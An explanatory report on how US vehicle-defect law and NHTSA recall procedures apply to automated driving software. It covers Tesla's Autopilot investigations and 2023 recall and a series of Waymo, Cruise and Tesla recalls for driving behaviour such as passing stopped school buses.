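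A case about the brakes on GM's X-cars, a group of compact models, suggests one way to decide what counts as a defect. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the *Wheels* presumption but described it as covering failures that result from the defect. NHTSA cites the 1988 appeal for the principle that a finding of defect may depend on how often similar vehicles fail. A driving network might be compared with other companies' networks or with human drivers, and the choice could determine whether it is found defective.

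### Software, early action and inattentive drivers

*Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02* (NHTSA, September 2016) explains how the agency would apply these decisions to automated driving. The agency counts software as motor vehicle equipment, including updates installed after sale and the "programs, instructions, code, and data" that operate a computer. A network's weights are data, so they seem to fit this description even though nobody wrote them as instructions.

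NHTSA doesn't believe it has to wait for anyone to be hurt. If it doesn't know why a system fails, it relies on the record of failures, as in *Wheels*. If it knows the root cause of a hazard, it may find a defect before any failure has occurred on the road. Suppose a carmaker's own tests show that its network misses every flat trailer. NHTSA could argue that it knows the source of the danger and doesn't need to count crashes. The carmaker might answer that a test result describes the behaviour without explaining it. For a learned system, it is unclear how far back an investigator must go to find the "root cause". It could be the network's reliance on windows and tail lights, or the shortage of pictures that produced that reliance.

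In the bulletin, NHTSA also extends the idea of foreseeable abuse to inattention. If an electronic gear lever doesn't let drivers feel which gear the car is in, some will get out wrongly believing that it is in park. NHTSA therefore expects the maker to provide an effective warning or another safeguard, such as immobilising the car when the door opens. It applies the same reasoning to a system that drives part of the time but doesn't adequately allow for the driver being distracted when they have to take over. Such a car could be defective even if its network performed exactly as its developers expected, because its makers relied too heavily on the driver's attention.

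Software can also become dangerous after sale. NHTSA warned that it may treat a maker's failure to provide secure updates as a defect if that failure creates a safety risk. A maker would have difficulty relying on the *Wheels* exception for ageing parts, because a network's weights don't wear out, although the network may perform less well as road layouts and vehicles change.

The Safety Act treats whether a defect exists and whether it creates an unreasonable risk as separate questions. The bulletin goes further than the statute clearly does, because NHTSA wrote that, for software, an unreasonable safety risk itself "constitutes a defect compelling a recall". Under that reading, investigators would not have to find anything wrong with a network apart from the danger it causes. But the bulletin doesn't have the force of law, and a manufacturer could contest the reading in court. The Department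 of Transportation still had the bulletin on its website in June 2026.

### From preliminary evaluation to recall query

An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA's engineers study complaints and crash reports and ask the maker for its records. If they still suspect a safety defect, they move to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests, inspections and comparisons with similar models. They may close the case at either stage. If they think a recall is necessary, they normally ask the maker to conduct one before the agency starts the formal process of ordering it.

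A recent evaluation shows that this process depends little on a broken part. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride's automated driving system (ADS) after crashes in Texas. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, quotes the agency's statement that each crash "involved the competence of the ADS". The behaviours in question were changing lanes, responding to other vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

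Once a maker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to file a report under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations. It must then notify owners and provide a free remedy, which for software may be an over-the-air update. If NHTSA doubts that the recall covered enough vehicles or that the remedy works, it can open a recall query.

The Part 573 form works well for a faulty batch of parts. These invented entries show what happens when a maker uses it for a learned behaviour:

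| Entry on the form | Wheels from a bad batch | A network that misses hay wagons |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The wheel and its part number | The driving software |
| Cause | A supplier's furnace ran too cold | Too few pictures of flat trailers in training, perhaps |
| Estimated percentage with the defect | 2% | 100% |

The 2 per cent figure for the wheels means that an owner has a 1 in 50 chance of having a bad set. The network's figure is 100 per cent only because every car runs the same software, so it doesn't show how often the cars will fail. NHTSA would need a separate estimate of that to judge the risk. For example, if 50,000 cars each meet a hay wagon once in ten years on average, the fleet will have about 5,000 dangerous encounters a year, nearly all of them on farm roads.

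The component entry is more of a practical difficulty than a legal one. The U.S. Code requires details of a component only if the defect "involves a specific component or components", so Congress allowed for defects that don't. But "driving software" covers the network, the planning code and much else, so naming it as the component identifies the problem only broadly.

A maker may not know the cause of a defect, or may only restate the behaviour, for example by writing that the software can fail to detect certain trailers. The recall can still be valid, because a defect can be established without identifying its root cause, but other developers learn little about how to avoid the same mistake.

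Makers also have to describe how the replacement part differs from the original. An engineer can measure a thicker wheel, but retraining may change nearly every weight in a network. A list of those changes wouldn't show whether the car now stops for hay wagons or has become worse at spotting cyclists; only tests can. A recall query about retrained software therefore needs to cover new errors as well as the old one. Robotaxi companies have completed these forms for driving behaviour despite the poor fit.

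### What changed for automated vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor NHTSA has rewritten the definition of a defect for automated vehicles. The wording is the same as in 2016, although its paragraph number has changed.

The main proposal in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would add a section on automated vehicles to the Safety Act. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles. In February 2026, a House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). The U.S. Congress record of the bill as introduced lists four sections of the Safety Act, but not the one that defines a defect. A separate House bill on transport funding includes safety rules for automated trucks.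 It had not become law by 18 November, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported on a campaign to abandon it.

NHTSA has made more changes to the surrounding rules. In 2025 it eased the order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated systems, and in June 2026 it withdrew a voluntary oversight programme proposed under President Biden. It has also proposed removing requirements that make sense only with a human driver, such as a brake pedal. Under the brake proposal, cars would still have to stop within the same distances. But Covington notes that the standard would not cover whether a car brakes when it should, which NHTSA considers a separate question about the driving system. A car could therefore comply even if its driving system never braked for a hay wagon.

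NHTSA now wants to write standards for how automated vehicles drive. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency would first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs, then devise tests to measure them. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The plan's entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

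Such tests would give learned driving systems part of the specification they lack. A car that failed one could be recalled for breaking a safety standard, which is a separate ground from having a defect, so the government would not have to show a significant number of failures on the road. Passing would not prove that a car has no defect, because no test can include every rare object, and a network trained specifically to pass might learn cues that work on a test track but not behind a hay wagon.

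## Tesla Autopilot: from no defect found in 2017 to recall in 2023

NHTSA closed its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect. In December 2023, near the end of a second investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in a recall that covered every version of the system. Each investigation included a fatal crash in which a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing its path. NHTSA didn't call the car's failure to respond to the trailer a defect in either case, but it changed its mind about whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers watching the road.

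Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and stays ready to take over.

### Why missing the trailer was not a defect

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer at a highway junction near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The day was clear and the road dry, but neither the car nor the driver braked. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed investigation PE16-007, estimated that the driver could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds. He had last touched the controls less than two minutes before the crash, to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour.

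The investigation covered 43,781 cars and examined whether Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking might not "function as designed". Emergency braking is a separate system that works whether or not Autopilot is on. In these Teslas, it braked only if the camera and the radar both detected a threat. The camera's chip, made by Mobileye, relied on a large dataset of vehicles photographed from behind.

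The agency explained the miss in footnote 8 of its report. The side of a tractor-trailer was not a "true" target in the camera's dataset, and the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was crossing its path. The footnote doesn't make clear whether the dataset had no side views of trailers or included them as things to ignore. Either way, the camera was working as trained, much like the network that missed the hay wagon.

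NHTSA added that Tesla and its competitors designed their systems to avoid braking for no reason. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces needless braking, but it also makes misses more likely. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in one harmless scene in 1,000 and detects a crossing trailer half the time. If their errors are independent, the car brakes needlessly in one harmless scene in a million, but it brakes for only a quarter of the trailers. Needless braking is a hazard too. NHTSA later spent four years investigating 695,000 Teslas that slowed unexpectedly, and closed the case in July 2026 because drivers faced little demonstrated danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

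NHTSA compared the braking system with other makers' systems to decide what it should have been able to do. An NHTSA-sponsored research project had concluded in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles. The agency asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers whether this had changed, and none said that their systems, up to the 2016 model year, were meant to brake for crossing traffic. It also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing in front of it.

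The agency concluded that braking for the trailer was outside the system's "expected performance capabilities". Without comparing the system with other makers' systems, it could have said only that the camera did what its dataset had prepared it to do. But such a comparison can't reveal a weakness that every maker's system shares. The comparison also concerned emergency braking, which backs up someone who is already driving. The same limit is more dangerous in a car that steers itself for long stretches, because the driver may have stopped watching.

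NHTSA considered how Autopilot monitored drivers and where it could be used. Autopilot checked for a driver by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a while, it showed a warning, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and began to slow the car after another five seconds. In September 2016 Tesla added a "strike-out", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver kept ignoring the alerts. The manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the system would work on any road.

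NHTSA cited the *Wheels* rule on foreseeable abuse. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated, and had tested safeguards. The agency concluded that these steps appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk.

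The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation on 19 January 2017. It had identified no defect in Tesla's Autopilot or automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". It also wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. In a footnote, it called driver misuse of such systems an emerging issue that it would continue to monitor.

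### The disputed 40 per cent

Newspapers paid more attention to NHTSA's calculation, in the same report, that the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) collects several of the headlines, including Bloomberg's "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes".

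Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing it would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued and got the data in November 2018. NHTSA's method was to divide crashes by miles:

Before Autosteer: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

After Autosteer: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

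That is a fall of 39 per cent. But for most of the cars, Tesla had not supplied the mileage at which it installed Autosteer. The firm sorted the cars by what NHTSA knew about them:

| Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 with a known mileage at installation | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| 8,881 with a gap between the last reading before and the first reading after | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
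| 14,260 with no reading before | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| 14,791 that NHTSA treated as having Autosteer from new | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

(The remaining 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the totals.)

If a car's first mileage reading was 20,000 miles and came after Autosteer was installed, some of those miles had been driven without Autosteer. NHTSA counted none of those earlier miles, but it did count any crash during them in which the airbag deployed. Of the 86 crashes it counted before installation, 18 involved cars with no miles counted for that period, which made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. The second group had a similar problem, because NHTSA left out the miles driven in the gap between readings, which were 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation.

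For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. These cars were only 13 per cent of the total, and Quality Control Systems Corp. warned that even these cars' records might not be accurate enough to measure Autosteer's effect with confidence. For example, cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, the opposite of what one would expect. Both calculations also include all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The firm pointed out that NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas that never had Autopilot, but hadn't asked for data on those Teslas.

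By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the firm's report came out, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing it "with interest". The evidence is too poor to show whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common. But this doesn't undermine the decision to close the case, because NHTSA didn't mention the crash rate in its conclusions.

### Hands on the wheel, but not watching

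NHTSA opened the second investigation in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022.

By then the agency had examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact in the crashes with video. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though the cars recorded all of them as having their hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars had given no attention warning until the final minute, and four of those had given none since the driver last switched Autopilot on.

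These drivers appeared to have met the monitoring system's requirements, but the system measured hands on the wheel rather than attention to the road. The crashes are therefore hard to blame entirely on people who ignored instructions. NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It excluded 489, for example because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or there was too little data. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, sorts the other 467 into three groups.

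In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less severely. In another 145, the car lost its grip, often in the wet, and left the road. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in such conditions but didn't prevent it. In the last 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

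The frontal crashes were the most serious, and 13 of them killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where this could be measured, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Where investigators could tell what the driver did, 82 per cent of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

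NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems, and this time Tesla did badly. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted, and a firmer push turned Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested to drivers that they weren't in control, whereas other makers used words such as "assist". NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving.

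The agency described this combination as a mismatch, so neither part had to be defective by itself. Checking for hands on the wheel might be enough in a car that only nudges the driver back into the lane, but a car that drives for miles without help needs stronger checks because its driver has less reason to watch the road. Tesla could have corrected the mismatch by strengthening the checks or limiting where and how Autopilot worked.

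NHTSA's crash figures can't show how often people using Autopilot stop paying attention, because they leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. The agency also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes serious enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. This time the agency looked at how each crash happened and whether the driver could have avoided it, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. Under *Wheels*, it needed to show a significant number of failures but didn't need a failure rate.

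### What Tesla recalled, and what it disputed

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. In the recall report, Tesla said the defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. The description does not mention a camera or a network failing to recognise something.

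Tesla explained little in its other entries on the recall form. It gave the component as "Vehicle Software", estimated that 100 per cent of the cars had the defect, and reported no cause. It wrote that the new component differed from the old one by including the remedy.

The remedy was a free over-the-air update. It made the warnings more prominent and checked the driver more strictly just after Autopilot came on and when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. It also suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated strike-outs. To stop drivers switching off Autosteer by accident, Tesla added an option that turned off cruise control with it, so that the car would slow noticeably.

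Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve NHTSA's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It maintained that the driver operates the car and is responsible for its movement whenever Autosteer is on, an argument juries have not always accepted. It had found only nine warranty claims that might be related. NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". Both agreed that the controls might be insufficient, but they disagreed on the analysis behind that finding. Because Tesla chose to recall the cars, no court had to decide whether NHTSA was right.

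### A new standard or new evidence?

The change is clearest in how NHTSA treated a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as the Model S had in Williston seven years earlier. After Williston, NHTSA explained in detail why the sensors had not responded and found that this was a normal limit of the technology. In its published account of Warrenton, NHTSA doesn't discuss the sensors. It notes that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and counts the crash as evidence that Autopilot didn't keep drivers attentive.

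In 2017 NHTSA mainly asked whether each system performed as designed, but by 2024 it was assessing the driver and the car together. It accepted that the frontal crashes happened when a Tesla met something it couldn't detect or respond to, but it expected the driver to compensate for that limit. The recall didn't require Tesla to retrain its networks, so even if the remedy worked perfectly, a Tesla might still fail to recognise the side of a trailer and the driver would brake instead.

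Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, the camera's inability to detect trailers from the side is a functional insufficiency and the driver's inattention is foreseeable misuse. The standard treats them as separate contributors to a crash. NHTSA found the defect in Tesla's measures against the misuse and did not address the insufficiency.

The law did not change between 2017 and 2023. In 2017 NHTSA had already cited the rule on foreseeable misuse and written that makers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". With evidence that Tesla's safeguards didn't work, it could have found the same defect then.

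NHTSA had much better evidence in the second investigation. The records of what drivers were doing are more convincing than the higher number of crashes, since the second investigation covered about 46 times as many cars. In 2017 NHTSA had relied on Tesla's account of its safeguards and on a strike-out feature that was only a few months old. Five years later it had records of drivers who had satisfied the monitoring system and still driven into a parked fire engine or police car without reacting.

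But NHTSA already knew in 2017 that Autopilot worked on any road, that Tesla's engineers had foreseen inattentive drivers, and that the driver in the Williston crash had had at least seven seconds to react. The NTSB investigated the same crash and criticised Autopilot's design later that year. In 2017 NHTSA was satisfied that Tesla had considered misuse and responded to it. In 2024 it applied a harder test, asking whether that response had kept drivers attentive. It also compared how Tesla and other makers supervised drivers, and Tesla was unusual. The 2017 comparison had been of emergency braking, where Tesla was typical.

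NHTSA seems to have applied an existing rule more strictly in 2023 than in 2017, and with far better evidence. To meet its duty, a maker that anticipates misuse and adds a safeguard now also has to check that the safeguard works on the road.

### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. According to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA already knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the update, none with a reported injury. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost traction; and in five, the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer.

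Twenty crashes in about four months don't show that the remedy failed, because the number might have been higher without it. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, and with Autopilot on and off. With those figures, it could make a much fairer comparison than it did in 2017.

The letter also lists problems that don't depend on crash counts. On cars already on the road, the option that prevents accidental disengagement was off by default, and owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving. When they covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also altered the stricter check that follows switching Autopilot on, and NHTSA asked why.

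Tesla had meanwhile released two other updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning, and the other was meant to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall didn't include these updates and whether Tesla planned to file another recall. If the updates remedy a safety defect, that defect may lie partly in how the car drives, not only in how it supervises the driver.

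Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that no monitoring technology will force drivers to pay attention. Once a car takes over the steering, she said, the driver's brain has little left to do, and people can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere. If she is right, better warnings can reduce the mismatch but not remove it, and Tesla would also have to limit what Autopilot does or improve what it can detect.

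Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive. CBT News, reporting on a later investigation of 2.9 million Teslas, still listed Autopilot among the systems under investigation. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a result or closed the recall query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

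NHTSA has not ruled out treating perception as part of a defect. In a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, the agency noted that the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in several crashes in poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026).

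## Recalls of driving behaviour in robotaxis and automated driving software

Tesla's Autopilot recall changed how the car supervises its driver. A robotaxi has no driver to supervise, so a recall for dangerous driving has to change how the car itself drives. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed at least eight such recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. For each one it had to describe a driving mistake, and the wording affects what counts as the defect and when Waymo can claim to have fixed it.

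### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation that October, listed only this incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high".

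Waymo explained the defect on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which makers declare a safety defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo had designed its automated driving system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, it changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

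A much simplified rule shows how a new prediction can have this effect. Suppose a waiting car drives on if

p × B > M

where p is the estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus, B is the penalty for blocking it and M is the penalty for moving. Let B be 10 and M be 4. If the old software puts p at 0.1, the left side is 1 and the car waits. If the new software puts p at 0.5 in the same scene, the left side is 5 and the car goes, although nobody has changed either penalty.

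Waymo added that the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" while a car passed a bus. It gave this as a reason the danger was limited, and reported no collisions. The working sensors also make the case very different from the Tesla crash in Williston. The Waymo cars responded to the bus before driving on, whereas the Tesla's camera and radar didn't respond to the trailer.

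Every affected car ran the same software, so an engineer couldn't have compared a faulty car with a sound one from that group. But Waymo still had the earlier software, which had the same feature for keeping out of the way and didn't produce this behaviour. Running both versions on a recording of the same bus would be the software equivalent of comparing a failed part with a sound one.

### Twelve citations

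The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. (This was the day of the Atlanta incident, but NHTSA describes that car as stopping first, so these may be two events.)

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and identified the behaviour. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. By the time Waymo filed the recall form, all the cars had been running the new software for more than three weeks.

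Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had issued 20 by 5 December, according to The Washington Times (2025), and its officials pointed to at least three incidents after the update. Some of the other citations may have had causes that the recall didn't cover. Waymo's engineers had been investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes done so before August too.

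The recall therefore covers only cars that pass stopped school buses because the software calculates that the cars are in the way. Waymo could remove that behaviour completely, and its cars could still pass stopped buses for other reasons. A parent would probably consider the problem unsolved, and so might NHTSA, since a defect in performance doesn't depend on the cause.

### Perception, prediction, priority or choice

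A driving system has to detect what is around it (perception), estimate what other road users will do next (prediction) and choose between conflicting aims, such as continuing to move and staying clear of workers (priority). In some recalls, the car did what its designers deliberately set it to do. The makers don't sort their recalls into these categories, and some of the classifications below are inferences from brief descriptions.

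| Recall | Vehicles | What they did | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2022 | 53,822 | Rolled slowly through stop signs | Deliberate setting |
| Cruise, 2023 | 950 | Could pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still | Perception and priority |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed truck | Prediction |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Could hit a utility pole | Priority, plus a gap in the map |
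| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Probably perception |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Prediction and priority |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but didn't stop | Probably priority |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, priority or both |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Probably perception |
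| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Probably perception |

Tesla's recall is the easiest to classify. Its engineers had given a test version of Full Self-Driving a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through some junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. The feature worked only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and speed limits were low. Many drivers do the same, but it is illegal. Tesla turned the feature off with an update.

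Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, Quartz reported. Engineers who later examined the data found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. This error triggered a response that would have been reasonable after a minor scrape.

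In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix touched a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo partly blamed the way the pickup was being towed, but the fact that two cars made the same mistake within minutes points to the software they shared. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, describes the risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

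The pole and flood cases are less obvious. Before the 2024 recall, a Waymo in a Phoenix alley hit a utility pole because its software had assigned the pole a low damage score, which understated how bad a collision would be. In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Detection worked at least partly, but the response was too weak. If the software couldn't tell how deep the water was, perception also contributed.

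In the construction-zone recall, Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars might enter the zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing" avoiding other dangers on the freeway, because they hadn't recognised the zone, or both. In one set of incidents, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Swerving into a closed lane to avoid a slow lorry would be an error of prioritisation, whereas mistaking the cones for stray objects would be an error of perception. The two errors need different corrections, though they may look the same to a construction worker.

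### What the forms don't disclose

Waymo left the cause entry blank in the school-bus, flood and construction filings, and did not disclose in any of them whether the behaviour was learned in training or written by hand. Press accounts of the two November recalls don't establish this either.

In the school-bus case, the changed prediction method was probably learned at least in part, since Waymo's researchers have published neural networks that predict how road users will move. The feature for avoiding priority vehicles sounds more like something engineers specified. If so, the cars drove past buses because of how a trained component and a designed one interacted, and each might have passed its own tests. But Waymo could also have trained the avoidance feature, or changed the prediction method by hand.

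NHTSA can establish a defect without knowing whether the fault was in a written rule or a trained network, but the difference matters for the repair. An engineer can check a corrected rule by reading it, but has to test a retrained network with buses of different shapes, in the rain, on hills and behind parked vans. In the filing, Waymo described its testing of the hotfix only as "successful validation", without reporting what the tests were or how many encounters with buses they included.

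According to the recall forms, the school-bus recall covers software released between August and November 2025, which is consistent with a mistake introduced by a particular change. The flood and construction recalls go back to March 2022, so Waymo didn't trace those behaviours to a recent release. They look more like limits the system had from the start, which Waymo noticed only when its cars met conditions that exposed them. They would probably count as functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

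NHTSA's records add little about causes. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the flood recall, lists the problem under "electrical system". In the towed-truck case, NHTSA asked Waymo for the component's part number, and Waymo answered "N/A" in its filing.

### New software, new maps or fewer roads

A company can remedy a driving behaviour by changing the software, the maps, or the places and conditions in which its cars operate. Waymo has done all three, sometimes in one recall.

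Waymo remedied the school-bus problem with new software. It said the system would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying still for a bus. In the simplified rule, this is like raising M from 4 to 100 whenever the stop arm is out, so that the car waits even if p is 1. Waymo didn't report whether it had also corrected the predictions. If it hadn't, a car could still wrongly calculate that it was blocking a bus, which might matter in situations the new priority doesn't cover. The change could also cause harm if a car waiting for a school bus really was blocking an ambulance.

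A map can compensate for a weakness in a car's software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) specifies that the June 2024 recall applied to cars with an older map as well as older software. The new map included the edge of the alley, which should help in mapped alleys like the one in Phoenix. But it doesn't change how the software handles poles elsewhere, so Waymo changed the software too.

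On the day of the flooding incident, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy didn't make the cars any better at dealing with water, and the final remedy was still in development in May. Restricting where and when cars drive is the easiest remedy to verify, because anyone with the fleet's location records can check where the cars went. But it depends on forecasting floods correctly, and it makes the service less useful.

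The June construction recall combined these approaches. Waymo first restricted freeway driving, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

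Waymo owns all of its cars, so it can update them quickly, without notifying owners or waiting for them to install anything. The school-bus update reached every affected car in 12 days. But a high completion rate is less reassuring for a software recall than for a wheel recall, which mostly requires fitting a sound replacement. If the new software doesn't correct the behaviour, every car in the fleet still has the defect.

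### Incidents after the school-bus fix

Waymo said in December 2025 that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed, and one of its officials says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* that an incident on 1 December showed the changes had not resolved the problem. The NTSB opened its own inquiry, which includes a case of a school bus being passed in Austin on 12 January 2026.

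Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

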